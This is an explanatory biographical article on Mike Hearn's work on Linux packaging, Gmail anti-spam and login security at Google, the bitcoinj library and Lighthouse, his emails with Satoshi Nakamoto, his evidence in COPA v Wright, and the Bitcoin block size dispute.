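# Mike Hearn's career: Google, Bitcoin, Corda and writing on AI

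## Who is Mike Hearn, and what did he do at Google?

Mike Hearn is a software engineer who worked on account security at Google, became one of the first developers of the digital currency Bitcoin, and later led development of Corda, a ledger for businesses. He now runs Hydraulic, a company that makes tools for software developers. In outline:

- 2002 to about 2005: open-source work on Linux, partly as a computer science student at Durham University in England
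- 2006 to January 2014: Google, first on Maps and Earth, then on Gmail spam, signup abuse and login security
- January 2014 to January 2016: full-time work on Bitcoin, which he had first tried out in 2009 while at Google
- After Bitcoin: lead platform engineer at R3, the company behind Corda
- Since then: Hydraulic

It's All Widgets' *Mike Hearn* (2023), a podcast page with a short biography, gives Hearn's years at Google. The month he quit Bitcoin comes from Bitcoin Wiki's *Mike Hearn*.

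### Wine, CodeWeavers and autopackage

Hearn was 18 when he talked to Miller about his first sizeable project, autopackage, in *Young project leader hopes to make Linux software installation easier*. He had started coding it in about July 2002. Different groups assemble their own versions of Linux, called distributions, each with its own way of installing programs and its own selection of shared code libraries. A program built for one distribution often fails on another, so volunteers end up packaging the same program repeatedly. Autopackage let a program's developers build a single installer that would run on any distribution and find the libraries the program needed, however the user had installed them.

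Hearn decided against the easier route of copying every library into the program itself. Downloads would have been larger, at a time when most people still used dial-up, and programs would have used more memory. A security fix to a shared library would also no longer have reached the programs that relied on it.

Version 1.0 of autopackage was out by March 2005, when Hearn (2005), in *Autopackage 1.0*, told Wine's developers that supporting other projects already took up his time. The drawing program Inkscape and the word processor AbiWord adopted it, but the big distributions did not. By the time Vashishtha interviewed the team for *A conversation with the autopackage team*, other people maintained the project. One of them, Isak Savo, admitted that they had perhaps been "a bit naive" in hoping for wider acceptance. Critics disliked that each package was an executable script, but Savo answered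 that ordinary Linux packages also run scripts during installation. He had a weaker answer to the complaint that autopackage wrote into the directory that distributions manage themselves.

Hearn got involved with Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux, through a job. In his gap year he was building a web application on a Linux machine at a British research company, and he needed Internet Explorer to test it. He tried CrossOver, the version of Wine sold by CodeWeavers, and found that the mouse cursor landed in the wrong place in a map viewer. Within a few days he had written his first patch, he told Vincent (2004) in *Interview with Mike Hearn*. By February 2004 Hearn (2004), in *User:Mike Hearn*, described himself as a Durham student working part time for CodeWeavers. As a Wine developer, he would pick an arbitrary program and debug it until it worked, whichever part of the code that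 involved.

Hearn came to regard desktop Linux as a failure. In *On Native Bitcoin Apps, Open Source Communities* (2015), he said the effort had "sunk into the sand" and blamed developers who treated open source as the goal rather than a means to software people wanted. By then he was making the same complaint about Bitcoin.

### His roles at Google

Hearn's first work at Google was debugging and fixing its maps and satellite imagery products when they broke, according to a summary of a 2025 interview by CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site. That sounds like site reliability engineering, Google's name for keeping its live services running. He tired of the work and moved to Gmail.

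The best account of what followed is Hearn (2014), *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*, a long message he sent to a mailing list on secure messaging eight months after leaving. In it he said he had spent about seven and a half years at Google, about four and a half of them on the Gmail abuse team. If those four and a half years ran up to his departure, he joined the team around the middle of 2009. That fits with Hearn (2010), *google contact?*, a reply to angry network operators that he signed from Gmail engineering at Google Switzerland. From about mid-2010 he was tech lead of a new team fighting account hijacking, in which someone takes over another person's account, usually with a stolen password. In February 2013 the byline of Hearn (2013), *An update on our war against account hijackers*, gave his title as Google Security Engineer.

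Gmail's spam crisis began in 2006. When Hearn says "we" about its first years, he is mostly describing his colleagues' work.

### How Gmail judged incoming mail

The oldest spam filters searched for telltale phrases, and spammers beat them by randomising the text. Blocking the internet addresses that sent spam worked better, because a spammer had to pay for a new address. Gmail's filter, which another engineer designed, extended that idea by giving each sender a reputation, a score from 0 to 100. If a sender scores 70, the filter takes its mail to be legitimate about 70% of the time. The score is a moving average of the filter's own verdicts and users' clicks on the "report spam" and "not spam" buttons, with the clicks weighted more heavily.

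Gmail at first kept scores for sending domains, and then for other features of a message, such as its links. Scores also spread between features, so an unknown address that sends a link already known to be bad takes on the link's bad score. A spammer therefore has to change every feature at once, because reusing one with a bad score gives the new ones bad scores too.

Speed decided many of these fights. The filter has to let mail with no reputation through, because blocking it would leave no way to establish the sender's reputation. The first version took hours to settle on a score, long enough for spammers to finish a campaign, so Google replaced it with one that recalculated scores continuously. Hearn's own project was a related system that took down pages hosted on Google's services in real time once their reputation fell.

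Filters of this sort also assume that friends don't spam you. The spammers later exploited trust in two ways, first by sending from Gmail itself, whose mail no other provider could realistically block, and then by sending from the accounts of people the victim knew.

### Making bulk signups expensive

Hearn described the first move in April 2012 at a meeting of RIPE, a forum for European network operators. RIPE (2012) published a rough transcript, and his slides are also available (Hearn, 2012, *Abuse at scale*). When Gmail opened in 2004, users needed an invitation, and the record of who had invited whom was the team's main defence against spammers. In 2006 Google let anyone sign up. Gmail also left the sender's internet address out of mail written on its website, a deliberate choice to protect privacy that also hid spammers very well. The remaining obstacle was the CAPTCHA, the distorted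 text a visitor must type to prove they are human, and teams of workers in countries such as Bangladesh would solve a thousand of them for a dollar. Within months, spam at times made up more than half of the mail leaving Gmail. The problem was still in the news in February 2008, when BetaNews' *Spammers bypass Google's Gmail signup security* (2008) described bots and humans working together to register accounts.

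Google used machine learning to score each new signup for risk, and it scored each outgoing message on hundreds of features. When an account looked suspicious, Google locked it until the user typed in a code sent to a phone. Any phone would work, even a pay phone, but Google refused a number once it had been used for a couple of accounts. Spammers who had been buying CAPTCHA solutions for a tenth of a cent each now had to get phone numbers in bulk.

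Hearn says he built the anti-bot layer in Google's signup page. It randomly generated encrypted programs in JavaScript, the language that web pages run in the browser. These programs could detect automated signup scripts and were designed so that a bot's author would struggle to take them apart and learn what they checked. Hearn wrote in 2014 that they "entirely wiped" such scripts out. The 2023 biography makes the broader claim that he developed Google's primary bot-fighting system.

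Google still runs a very similar system. In January 2026, Search Engine Land's *Inside SearchGuard* analysed a version of Google's BotGuard script and found an invisible program, built to resist reverse engineering, that measures mouse movements and typing rhythm and checks for signs of automation tools. It dates BotGuard to around 2013 and does not mention Hearn. His slides from April 2012 already listed encrypted JavaScript among Gmail's signup defences, so BotGuard plausibly descends directly from that earlier system, but the evidence is the resemblance and his own biography.

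To gauge how well this worked, the team watched the black market, where specialist shops sold ready-made accounts to spammers. In 2012 Hearn put the normal price at $120 to $150 per thousand Gmail accounts, though one cheap seller charged about $70, and $5 or $6 for accounts at rival services. In his 2014 message, he said the price had started at about $25 and roughly quadrupled. The figures don't quite match, but both sources put Gmail's price at ten or more times that of its rivals. He thought the price could not go much higher, because above that level it pays to buy SIM cards and throw them away.

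Spammers who could not afford accounts looked for holes elsewhere in Google. When the company offered Gmail with higher sending limits to universities, it accepted ownership of an academic web domain as proof that an applicant was a university. In at least one country anyone could register such a domain, and thousands of fake universities appeared overnight. Google Maps had a form for emailing a location to a friend, protected by a CAPTCHA, but nobody had noticed that each solution stayed valid for two minutes. Using solutions supplied by human workers, a network of several hundred thousand infected machines sent tens of millions of messages in a few hours before Google shut down the feature. Hearn explained that Google had more than 10,000 engineers and product managers, few of whom were used to thinking about an attacker.

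### Hijacked accounts and scored logins

By Hearn's account, the attacks changed overnight in April 2010. New accounts had become so expensive that it was cheaper to steal old ones. Attackers broke into poorly defended websites, copied the lists of usernames and passwords, and tried the same pairs on Google. One gang tried more than a million pairs a day. Only 10 to 15% of Google users had reused their password, which Hearn thought was fairly good, but that still let the gang into more than 100,000 accounts a day. The hijacker then wrote to everyone in the victim's address book, which broke the rule about friends, as Hearn noted in a follow-up to his 2014 message.

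The team concluded that a correct password could no longer be enough. Google already offered two-step verification, where the user also types a code from a phone, but most people did not turn it on. So the team built a check that ran for everybody:

1. Someone enters a correct username and password, or a mail program does so automatically.
2. The system estimates how likely it is that the real owner is signing in. Google said in the 2013 post that more than 120 variables could enter into this. The one example it gave was a sign-in from a country oceans away from the last one.
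3. If the risk looks low, the login goes through and the user notices nothing.
4. If it looks high, the system asks a question, such as the phone number on the account or the answer to a security question. An owner should find that easy, and a thief holding a list of a million passwords should not.

In 2012 the system was classifying 60,000 to 100,000 logins a second, 2,000 to 3,000 of them on the web, each in under a tenth of a second. Hearn showed his audience a graph covering three days that January. The number of questions asked jumped several times an hour as attacks arrived, some of which he had seen reach 25 to 30 accounts a second. The number answered correctly stayed steady, because attackers were getting the password right and then failing the question.

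He gave a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning the share of all web logins in which someone had to answer a question and passed. By his traffic figures, that is two or three people every second, or around 200,000 a day. The rate also excludes owners who failed the question, which is surely the worse outcome. In comments under Google's 2013 post, a commuter said their chat program set off the check almost daily, and another user said they were shut out of an account after changing phone number. A third claimed to have got back into their own account through password recovery despite answering nearly everything wrong. If so, a hijacker could have bypassed the whole system the same way. These are anecdotes, but they illustrate how stricter questions keep out more owners as well as more thieves.

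By April 2012 Hearn thought hijacking through the Gmail website had been largely eliminated, though some other kinds remained. In the 2013 post, Google announced that the number of compromised accounts had fallen by 99.7% since the peak in 2011. The figure was Google's own, and Virus Bulletin's *VB data supports Google's claim to having reduced compromised accounts* (2013) pointed out that it left out hijackings nobody noticed. Virus Bulletin, which tests spam filters, also had data from eight months of supposedly legitimate mail. About one in 115 messages from Yahoo and almost one in 325 from Hotmail were spam, compared with fewer than one in 4,800 from Gmail. Most of the accounts sending spam had been hijacked. This is good evidence that Gmail was far ahead of its rivals at the time, but it can't confirm the 99.7% fall because it compares providers with each other, not Gmail with its own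 past.

A team built the login system, with Hearn as its technical lead for about two and a half years. He said that everyone on the abuse side dropped other work to join in.

### Abuse reports and privacy

Gorazd Božič of Slovenia's computer emergency response team, who spoke before Hearn at the RIPE meeting, had compared dealing with Google to reading Kafka. Hearn agreed that the episode did not reflect well on Google, then explained why mail to Gmail's abuse address got so little response. The address received around 40 reports a second at peak, nearly all from other networks' automated systems, and software reviewed almost all of them. Trusting outsiders had also gone wrong when a well-known security company sent Google a list of phishing sites that included a legitimate protest site. The security company had been telling paying customers that it could get things removed from Google.

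These defences all depended on Google seeing a lot of user data, including the contents of mail, login patterns and phone numbers. Hearn acknowledged in 2014 that a government could in theory deliberately trigger the abuse filter, wait for an anonymous user to verify a phone, and then demand the number, though he had never seen evidence of this. He also wrote that Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 had shown American and British intelligence tapping the login security system his team designed.

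He still opposed giving up that visibility. He thought end-to-end encryption, which hides a message from everyone but the sender and recipient, would cripple Gmail's method of spam filtering. The provider could not read mail to compute reputations, and spammers could submit false reports that mail was good. Moving the filter onto the user's phone would drain the battery and show spammers exactly which features to randomise. He suggested that an anonymous sender provably give up some bitcoins once, as a deposit, so that filters could attach a reputation to that payment instead of to a name.

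## What did he build for Bitcoin?

Hearn wrote two substantial programs for Bitcoin. The Java library bitcoinj let a phone send and receive coins without storing the whole block chain, and Lighthouse was a crowdfunding program. Both drew on what he had learned by emailing Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor.

### How Bitcoin records payments

A Bitcoin payment is a signed message called a transaction. Its inputs are coins the payer received earlier, and its outputs specify who gets how much. Full nodes check the signature and check that nobody has already spent the same coins. Miners collect valid payments into a block and race to find a number that brings the hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the block's header below a target. They can only guess, and the target adjusts so that somebody succeeds about every ten minutes. The winner receives new coins and the payers' fees.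 Each header contains the hash of the previous one, so anyone who wanted to alter an old payment would have to redo the work on that block and every later one, faster than all the other miners were adding new blocks.

### The emails with Satoshi Nakamoto

Hearn first wrote to Nakamoto on 12 April 2009, three months after Bitcoin's launch. He asked how a single chain could cope with millions or even billions of transactions an hour (Hearn, 2017, *Mike Hearn/Satoshi Nakamoto Email 1*). Nakamoto replied that Visa handled about 15 million internet purchases a day, roughly 170 a second, and that Bitcoin could already handle far more on existing hardware and "never really hits a scale ceiling". Hearn also asked whether someone with custom chips could overpower a network of ordinary computers. Nakamoto expected specialists with several graphics cards to run most nodes eventually.

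Hearn got the Windows-only program running on his Mac with Wine, the software he had worked on as a student. He sent Nakamoto 32.51 coins to test it, Nakamoto returned them with 50 more, and Hearn sent the 50 back. Then he lost interest. Hearn recalled in 2015 that he had thought the project would go nowhere because Nakamoto did not seem keen on marketing or project management. He returned after payment companies cut off WikiLeaks and someone pointed out online that Bitcoin would have got round the blockade.

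Hearn asked about scale again, more precisely, on 27 December 2010, at the start of *More BitCoin questions* (Hearn and Nakamoto, 2010). Visa had processed 62 billion transactions in 2009, or about 2,000 a second, and Hearn doubled that rate to allow for peaks. At one block every ten minutes, each block would have to hold 2.4 million payments. At 500 bytes per payment, that is 1.2 gigabytes, and Hearn understood the limit to be 500 kilobytes. That was the most the standard software would put in a block it mined itself, though it accepted blocks of up to one megabyte. He asked whether the 500-kilobyte limit was temporary.

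Nakamoto answered that the limit could go up in stages "once we have actual use closer to the limit". At very high volume there would be fewer, larger nodes, and ordinary users would run light programs that did not store the chain. This is good evidence that Nakamoto expected the limit to rise, which mattered in the later block size dispute. But Nakamoto gave no date and no procedure for deciding. Hearn noticed this at once and suggested writing down a schedule. He was less worried about hardware than about the rules becoming impossible to change once many different programs implemented them, as he said had happened with email.

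The last thread, Hearn and Nakamoto (2011), *Holding coins in an unspendable state for a rolling time window*, ended on 23 April 2011. Hearn worried that much of Bitcoin's potential lay in inactive features with few instructions, and asked whether Nakamoto planned to return to the community. Nakamoto replied, "I've moved on to other things," and left the project to lead developer Gavin Andresen and the others.

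The emails became public in August 2017. A guest posted the first thread on the text-sharing site Pastebin, and the Spanish-language news site CriptoNoticias credits a forum user called CipherionX with sharing the emails. The Pastebin text includes a May 2013 message in which Hearn forwarded the thread to an address beginning "satoshiarchive", so the leaked copy probably came from there. Hearn has since put emails on his own website as historical documents, and says none of them gives a clue to Nakamoto's identity.

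### His evidence in COPA v Wright

Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, publicly claimed in 2016 to be Nakamoto. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), an industry group, challenged the claim in the High Court in London, and Hearn gave evidence for COPA on 22 February 2024. Bitcoin Institute's *Mike Hearn testifies in COPA v Wright* (2024) quotes his witness statement at length.

On 9 July 2016, Hearn had dinner in London with Craig Wright, who claimed to be Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto. Jon Matonis, who believed Wright, wanted Hearn's opinion. Stefan Matthews of nChain, a company filing patents on Wright's work, came too. Hearn asked Wright about things he thought only Nakamoto would know, including the purpose of SIGHASH_SINGLE, a way of signing a transaction so that the signature covers only one of its outputs. Hearn said that Wright struggled, and that Matthews then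 told Wright not to answer. He thought some of Wright's other replies were "only slightly better than Star Trek-style technobabble".

SIGHASH_SINGLE was a fair test because the real Nakamoto had explained it. In Hearn and Nakamoto (2011), *Open sourced my Java SPV impl*, Nakamoto described several people negotiating a joint transaction, where one of them can use this mode to agree as long as their own output doesn't change. If the emails first came out in 2017, Wright could not have looked up this explanation before the dinner.

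The judge, Mellor (2024), wrote in *COPA v Wright Judgment* that he lacked the detail to make firm findings about exactly what happened at the dinner. If he had looked at the dinner in isolation, he might have seen some substance in the suspicions on both sides. Hearn remembered Matonis proposing the meeting, but Matonis wrote in an email at the time that Hearn had asked for the introduction. Hearn was also working for R3, which Wright called a competitor of nChain.

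Mellor decided the matter on the reliability of the witnesses. He found that Wright had forged documents "on a grand scale" and that Matthews had lied to support him. He thought it likely that Matonis had been behind the meeting and that Wright had struggled with some of the technical questions. He was satisfied that Hearn gave his evidence honestly and fairly. The dinner was a small part of the case against Wright, in which the judge found all 47 forgery allegations proved. COPA's barrister asked Hearn one question, whether he was Satoshi Nakamoto. According to Bitcoin Institute, he laughed and said no.

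### bitcoinj and payments on a phone

Hearn started writing bitcoinj after buying bitcoins from a stranger in a Zurich bar, having lost his coins from 2009. No phone wallets existed, so both men brought laptops, and they waited an hour for the payment to appear in a block. Hearn thought this was ridiculous. By the end of December 2010 he had Java code that could download and check the blockchain, and he made his first test payment with it a few days later.

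He released the library on 7 March 2011. He told Nakamoto about the release that day, and Bitcoin Wiki's *bitcoinj* gives the same date. *BitCoinJ v0.2* (Hearn, 2011), from June, mentions "the first release back in March". Bitcoin Austria's *devfest bitcoinj* gives 4 March, apparently the date of the first code in the public repository. A Bitcoin Institute timeline puts the library's development in 2012, which conflicts with these sources.

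The code carried Google's copyright, which caused some excitement. In *Google announces bitcoinj*, on the forum Hacker News, nas (2011) guessed correctly that an employee had written it in "20% time", the part of the week Google let staff spend on their own projects. Hearn had to assure people that Google was not about to accept bitcoins for advertising.

The library used simplified payment verification (SPV), which Nakamoto had outlined in the Bitcoin paper. SPV relies on a Merkle tree, a way of reducing a long list to a single hash. In a block with four payments, A, B, C and D, the miner hashes each one, then hashes A's hash together with B's and C's with D's, and finally hashes those two results together. The last hash, the root, goes into the block's header. If anyone changes a payment, the root changes.

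A phone can then check a payment to its owner as follows:

1. It downloads the header of every block. It checks that each one contains the previous header's hash and shows the required work, and it follows the chain with the most work behind it.
2. A full node sends it the payment, say C, along with the hashes it needs to get from C to the root. These are the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B, and together they form a Merkle branch.
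3. The phone hashes C, combines the result with D's hash, and combines that with the hash of A and B.
4. If the answer matches the root in the header, C is in the block. The phone counts the blocks added since then to judge how hard it would be to reverse the payment.

A header is 80 bytes, so at 144 blocks a day, a year of headers takes up about 4.2 megabytes. A year of full one-megabyte blocks takes up about 53 gigabytes, 12,500 times as much. The branch stays short because each level of the tree halves the number of hashes. For one payment among 2,000, the phone needs 11 hashes, since 2^11 is 2,048, and at 32 bytes each they total 352 bytes.

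At first bitcoinj saved storage but not bandwidth. Hearn and Nakamoto had each concluded that the phone should download every full block mined after the user installed the wallet, keep the user's payments and discard the rest. This was practical while blocks were small. In 2012 Hearn and Matt Corallo, another bitcoinj developer, proposed a filter that let full nodes send only the relevant payments, each with its Merkle branch.

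A matching branch proves less than a full node's checks. The phone can't check whether the payer's coins ever existed or whether the payer had already spent them, because that takes a record of every earlier payment. Its owner relies on miners having checked, on the reasoning that a miner who included a false payment would waste a lot of computing work when full nodes rejected the block. A node the phone connects to can't forge a branch, but it can leave a payment out of what it sends. If an attacker controls every node the phone connects to, the owner may not find out that a payment is missing.

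Payments that are not yet in a block are riskier still. In March 2011 Hearn suggested using Merkle branches to check these as well. Nakamoto pointed out that a branch is evidence of a payment only if it leads to a block that a miner has done the work for. Until then, the phone can only count how many of its connected nodes have passed the payment on. Hearn agreed. So bitcoinj could show a payment within seconds, as he had wanted in the bar, but the phone's owner had to trust those nodes until a miner put the payment in a block.

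The filters also had a privacy problem. A phone sends full nodes a Bloom filter, a compact pattern that matches all the user's addresses and, by chance, some of other people's. According to *Operating Modes*, part of Bitcoin's developer documentation, having fewer chance matches saves data but gives whoever runs the node a clearer view of which payments belong to the user. If a block holds 2,000 payments and the filter matches one in a thousand of other people's, the node sends about two irrelevant payments, which hide very little. At one in ten it sends about 200, which hide the user's payments much better. But if each payment takes 500 bytes, they add some 14 megabytes a day, more than a 2012 phone data plan could easily spare.

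Despite these limits, other developers adopted the library quickly. By March 2012 Android Wallet and the desktop program MultiBit were using it, according to the announcement of *BitCoinJ 0.4* (2012). A year later, *bitcoinj 0.9* (Hearn, 2013) also listed network crawlers and the gambling site SatoshiDice as users. By then developers could also choose full verification, though it required far more storage and processing.

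### Lighthouse and assurance contracts

Nakamoto's emails had also introduced Hearn to contracts, transactions that several people build together without having to trust one another. "A whole unexplored area of the system opens up before my eyes," he replied in March 2011. A month later he tried to apply the idea to his day job, by letting Gmail users lock up some coins as a deposit instead of verifying a phone number. Nakamoto explained that Google would sign a refund that took effect on an agreed date before the user paid in, so Google could never keep the money.

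Lighthouse used this kind of joint signing for assurance contracts, in which people pledge money but pay only if the total reaches a goal. If a project needs 10 coins and three backers pledge 5, 3 and 2, the total meets the goal and all three pay.

Each backer signs a transaction with one input, their own coins, and one output, which pays 10 coins to the project. The first backer's transaction is invalid on its own because it puts in 5 coins and pays out 10. But each backer signs in a mode that covers only the output and their own input, so other people can add inputs and Lighthouse can merge the pledges into one transaction. The first two pledges total 8 coins, and full nodes reject the merged transaction because it would create 2 coins from nothing. The third backer adds the missing 2 coins, which makes the transaction valid (leaving aside the miner's fee). Nobody can redirect the money,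 because changing the output would invalidate all three signatures.

The coins stay in the backers' own wallets until the joint transaction goes through. A backer who changes their mind spends the pledged coins, usually by sending them to another of their own addresses. If the backer with 2 coins does this, full nodes reject any joint transaction that includes that pledge, because its coins are already spent. The total drops back to 8, and the other two pledges still stand. On an ordinary crowdfunding site, a company holds the pledges or the card details, and backers have to trust it.

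The contract guarantees the total but can't show where the money came from. If pledges stop at 8 coins, the organiser can add the missing 2, collect all 10 and start work with only 8 coins from other people.

The same flaw caused more trouble for Hearn's most ambitious use of assurance contracts. In his last thread with Nakamoto, he had worried that once miners earned only fees, everyone would want a secure network and nobody would want to pay for it. He later suggested that large users fund mining through these contracts. Nolan (2015), on the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, objected that miners could turn the pledges into plain donations. A miner could supply any missing amount and get it back as part of the reward, so the pledges would pay out whether or not they reached the goal.

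Lighthouse went into public beta in January 2015, with funding from the Bitcoin investor Olivier Janssens. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin-Powered Crowdfunding App Lighthouse Has Launched* lists one project at launch, a 3.5-bitcoin appeal for the health charity Medic Mobile. CoinDesk reported that February that the appeal had met its target in 24 hours. A later appeal for BitSquare, a planned exchange, raised nearly half of its goal. Hearn still described this kind of crowdfunding as a long-term and very experimental plan, and he left Bitcoin less than a year after the launch. The program worked, but there is little sign that it became a regular source of money for anyone.

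### Full-time work and the 2014 warning

In February 2014, a month into full-time work on Bitcoin, Hearn was adding a feature to bitcoinj that let people restore a wallet from twelve written words. He was also worried about Bitcoin Core, the main program that runs the network. In *Bitcoin Core Development Falling Behind, Warns Bitcoinj's Mike Hearn* (2014), he said that many people sent in small fixes but only a handful did the difficult design work. The Bitcoin Foundation paid Andresen a salary, but most contributors to open-source projects work unpaid, and they burn out.

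Jeff Garzik, another Core developer, thought Hearn overstated the importance of team size. Hearn had measured it by activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and Garzik replied that such counts miss the most valuable work. Gregory Maxwell, for instance, wrote very little code, but his colleagues valued his contributions highly. This is a good argument against counting lines of code, but it doesn't answer Hearn's main concern, because a project that relies on Maxwell's judgement still relies on very few people.

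The two men agreed that most companies making money from Bitcoin contributed nothing to the software they depended on. Hearn's example was the exchange Mt. Gox, which had blamed Bitcoin for a known quirk in how Bitcoin identifies transactions. He thought the company had stopped reading even the release notes.

He also disliked how much the small team had to decide. Andresen and his colleagues wrote fixed transaction fees into the program, and these did not change when the price of a bitcoin did. Hearn called them "magic numbers" and said that leaving them to the developers was not feasible in the long run. He had used the same phrase in December 2010, when he asked Nakamoto about numbers including the block size limit.

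## Why did he leave Bitcoin in 2016, and was he right?

Hearn quit because Bitcoin Core's developers would not raise the block size limit and his attempt to go around them had failed. Later events supported much of what he said about small payments and how hard Bitcoin is to change. He was wrong about the price and about the network being close to collapse.

### How many payments fit in a block

In January 2016 a Bitcoin block could hold one megabyte. A simple payment takes up about 250 bytes, so a block had room for about 4,000. At one block every ten minutes, Bitcoin could handle just under 7 payments a second.

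In his departure essay, *The resolution of the Bitcoin experiment* (2016), Hearn called that figure out of date because payments had become more complex. Blocks also didn't fill up completely, because some miners had left their software on an old 750-kilobyte setting and others produced small or even empty blocks while payments waited. He blamed the small and empty blocks mostly on China's internet filtering. When someone deliberately flooded the network in July 2015, block sizes peaked at about 700 kilobytes. Hearn took this as the practical limit and put it at fewer than 3 payments a second, which is right if the average payment takes up 400 bytes or more.

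### The case for small blocks

Larger blocks make a full node more expensive to run. A year of full eight-megabyte blocks would take up about 420 gigabytes, eight times as much as a year of full one-megabyte blocks. If fewer people run nodes as a result, more users have to trust someone else to check that blocks follow the rules. Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin Core developer, expected growth to leave only large companies running nodes. He wanted Bitcoin to become a settlement layer, which records relatively few transfers while another system handles everyday payments.

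Large blocks can also favour large miners. A bigger block takes longer to reach other miners, especially those with slow connections, and until it arrives they waste work on a chain that others have already extended.

Gavin Andresen, who had led Bitcoin Core after Nakamoto, answered both objections in Andresen (2015), *Increase maximum block size*. He argued that the number of full nodes was already falling, mainly because people were moving to phones and convenient light wallets (the kind that Hearn's bitcoinj had made possible). He also argued that bandwidth was only one of a miner's costs, alongside electricity, labour and property. The move to phones and light wallets explains the past decline in nodes reasonably well, but larger blocks might still speed it up, as Andresen accepted.

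Hearn thought the small-block argument led to an absurd conclusion. If decentralisation is what makes Bitcoin good, and growth threatens decentralisation, then nobody should let Bitcoin grow. He replied that real usage was low and rising slowly, while computers kept improving.

### Bitcoin XT

Five people could change Bitcoin Core's code. Andresen and Jeff Garzik wanted a higher limit, but by Hearn's account the other three refused to touch it, one of them because he avoided anything controversial. So Andresen, Hearn and others took their plan to the miners. Andresen's proposal, BIP 101, worked as follows:

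1. A miner who supports the change puts a special version number in each new block, which counts as a vote.
2. Once 750 of 1,000 consecutive blocks carry that number, a two-week grace period begins. The change cannot take effect before 11 January 2016.
3. The limit then becomes eight megabytes. It doubles every two years, rising steadily in between, until it reaches 8,192 megabytes in 2036.
4. Full nodes that have not upgraded reject the first block above one megabyte, so their owners risk ending up on a separate chain.

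If each payment takes 250 bytes, eight-megabyte blocks allow about 53 payments a second. The 2036 limit would allow about 55,000, but full blocks of that size would add 1.2 terabytes of data a day. Andresen had picked eight megabytes partly on advice from Chinese miners with poor internet connections to the rest of the world.

Hearn (2015) announced Bitcoin XT on 15 August 2015 in *Bitcoin XT 0.11A*, where he wrote that Core had drifted so far from its principles that "a fork is the only way to fix things". In The Daily Dot's *Bitcoin is forking*, the XT developers described the dispute as one about growth and said they thought Nakamoto's plan for it had always been clear.

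Many Core developers thought 75% was too low and suggested 90% or 95%, according to Bitcoin Magazine (2015). If a quarter of the computing power stayed on the old chain, it could keep adding a block about every 40 minutes, leaving two versions of Bitcoin. Andresen chose 75% so that no single large mining pool, a group of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards, could veto the change. But Hearn wrote in his essay that two miners controlled more than half of all computing power. The larger of them must have had over a quarter, enough to block even a 75% vote alone.

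Eric Lombrozo, a developer who replied to the announcement, objected that this was not like forking an ordinary open-source project, because the ledger represented real people's assets. Adam Back (2015), in *Bitcoin XT Fork*, called the program under-tested and accused Andresen and Hearn of lobbying companies and the press while staying silent on the developers' mailing list. Hearn replied in the same thread that BIP 101 had followed months of public discussion and gone through the normal review. That is a fair defence of the proposal, but it doesn't address Back's complaints about testing or the threshold.

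Bitcoin Magazine reported that 7.2% of nodes were running XT by 16 August, and Hearn put the figure at about 15% within a few days of the launch. But only blocks counted as votes, and according to LearnBitcoin's *BIP 101 (Increase Block Size)*, the vote never came close to 75%.

XT did not get a fair hearing. The administrator of bitcoin.org and the main discussion forums held that XT lacked the developers' consensus and so was not really Bitcoin. By Hearn's account, the administrator deleted posts that mentioned XT and banned large numbers of users. Attackers, whom Hearn did not identify, then flooded XT nodes with junk traffic and knocked about a third of them offline. One node's owner said the attack had cut off the internet in five towns. The attackers also forced a mining pool to stop offering the vote, and months later they took the exchange Coinbase offline temporarily after it said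 it would run XT.

He also blamed two conferences called Scaling Bitcoin, which some Core developers organised in the second half of 2015. Back thought the conferences would give companies balanced information, but Hearn considered them a delaying tactic and stayed away. Miners and startups told him they were waiting for Core to raise the limit in December, but by the end of the month Core had no plan to do so.

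### The charges in the departure essay

Hearn published the essay on 14 January 2016 and announced that he had sold all his coins. He wrote that Bitcoin "has failed because the community has failed."

Hearn first pointed to congestion. ProHashing, a business that paid its customers in bitcoins, had complained that a payment might take 60 minutes or 14 hours, apparently at random. The usual reply was that full blocks create a queue, and users who need speed can pay a higher fee. Hearn answered that the fee needed to reach the front of the queue could change after someone had paid.

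He also wrote that miners' fees by then often exceeded what a credit card would cost. Whether they did depends on the size of the purchase, because a Bitcoin fee is based on how many bytes the payment takes up, not on how much money it moves. A 20-cent fee is more than a 3% card charge on a coffee but far less than the same charge on a car. Supporters of small blocks also thought fees were needed, since the miners' reward in new coins halves about every four years and some other income has to replace it.

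Hearn blamed the deadlock on Chinese miners, who he said controlled the chain. At a recent conference, people with over 95% of the computing power had sat on a single stage. He thought they feared that switching away from Core would look disloyal and frighten investors, and that bigger blocks would overwhelm their connections. Readers of LWN's *Hearn* (2016), a Linux news site's notice of the essay, argued about how much power this gave the miners. One of them, nybble41, said that full nodes also enforce the rules, so a miner who breaks them earns coins that no merchant will accept. Another, Fats, replied that a payment is worth nothing until a miner includes it in a block. Nybble41 agreed that loosening a rule takes a majority of miners, and raising the block size limit loosens a rule, so Hearn was right on the narrow point of who could stop XT.

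He was just as unhappy with the developers. A company would fire someone who did not share its goals, he wrote, but Core had no procedure for removing any of the five. Maxwell had also founded a company that hired several other developers, and Hearn said their views then moved towards their employer's. But nobody had to run Core's program, as XT had demonstrated. Core also removed one of the five less than four months later, though without any set procedure. In May 2016 the other developers withdrew the access of Andresen, Hearn's closest ally, after he publicly accepted Craig Wright's claim to be Nakamoto. They did so at first because they feared someone had hacked him, but they never restored his access.

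Hearn saw the dispute as one between two philosophies, rule by a "consensus of experts" and "ordinary people picking whatever policies make sense to them", and he sided with the ordinary people. XT was an odd way to give them a choice, because it gave votes to computing power, and by his own figures two miners could outvote everybody else. The forum bans are better evidence for his view, since people can't choose a policy they aren't allowed to read about.

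#### Segregated Witness and replace-by-fee

Core's own plan for more capacity was Segregated Witness, or SegWit, which moves signatures into a separate part of the block and counts them at a discount. Each block can hold four million units. An ordinary byte uses four units and a signature byte uses one. A 250-byte payment that is half signature data uses 125 × 4 + 125 = 625 units, so 6,400 such payments fit in a block, 60% more than before.

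Hearn also expected 60%, but called SegWit "an accounting trick" that made nothing more efficient and might delay the capacity problem by months at most. He was right that full nodes still have to download the signatures. But old nodes would accept SegWit's new blocks, so nobody had to upgrade by a deadline. SegWit also stopped other people from changing a payment's identifier by altering its signature, the flaw Mt. Gox had blamed for its losses. Developers needed that fix to build reliable payment systems on top of the chain.

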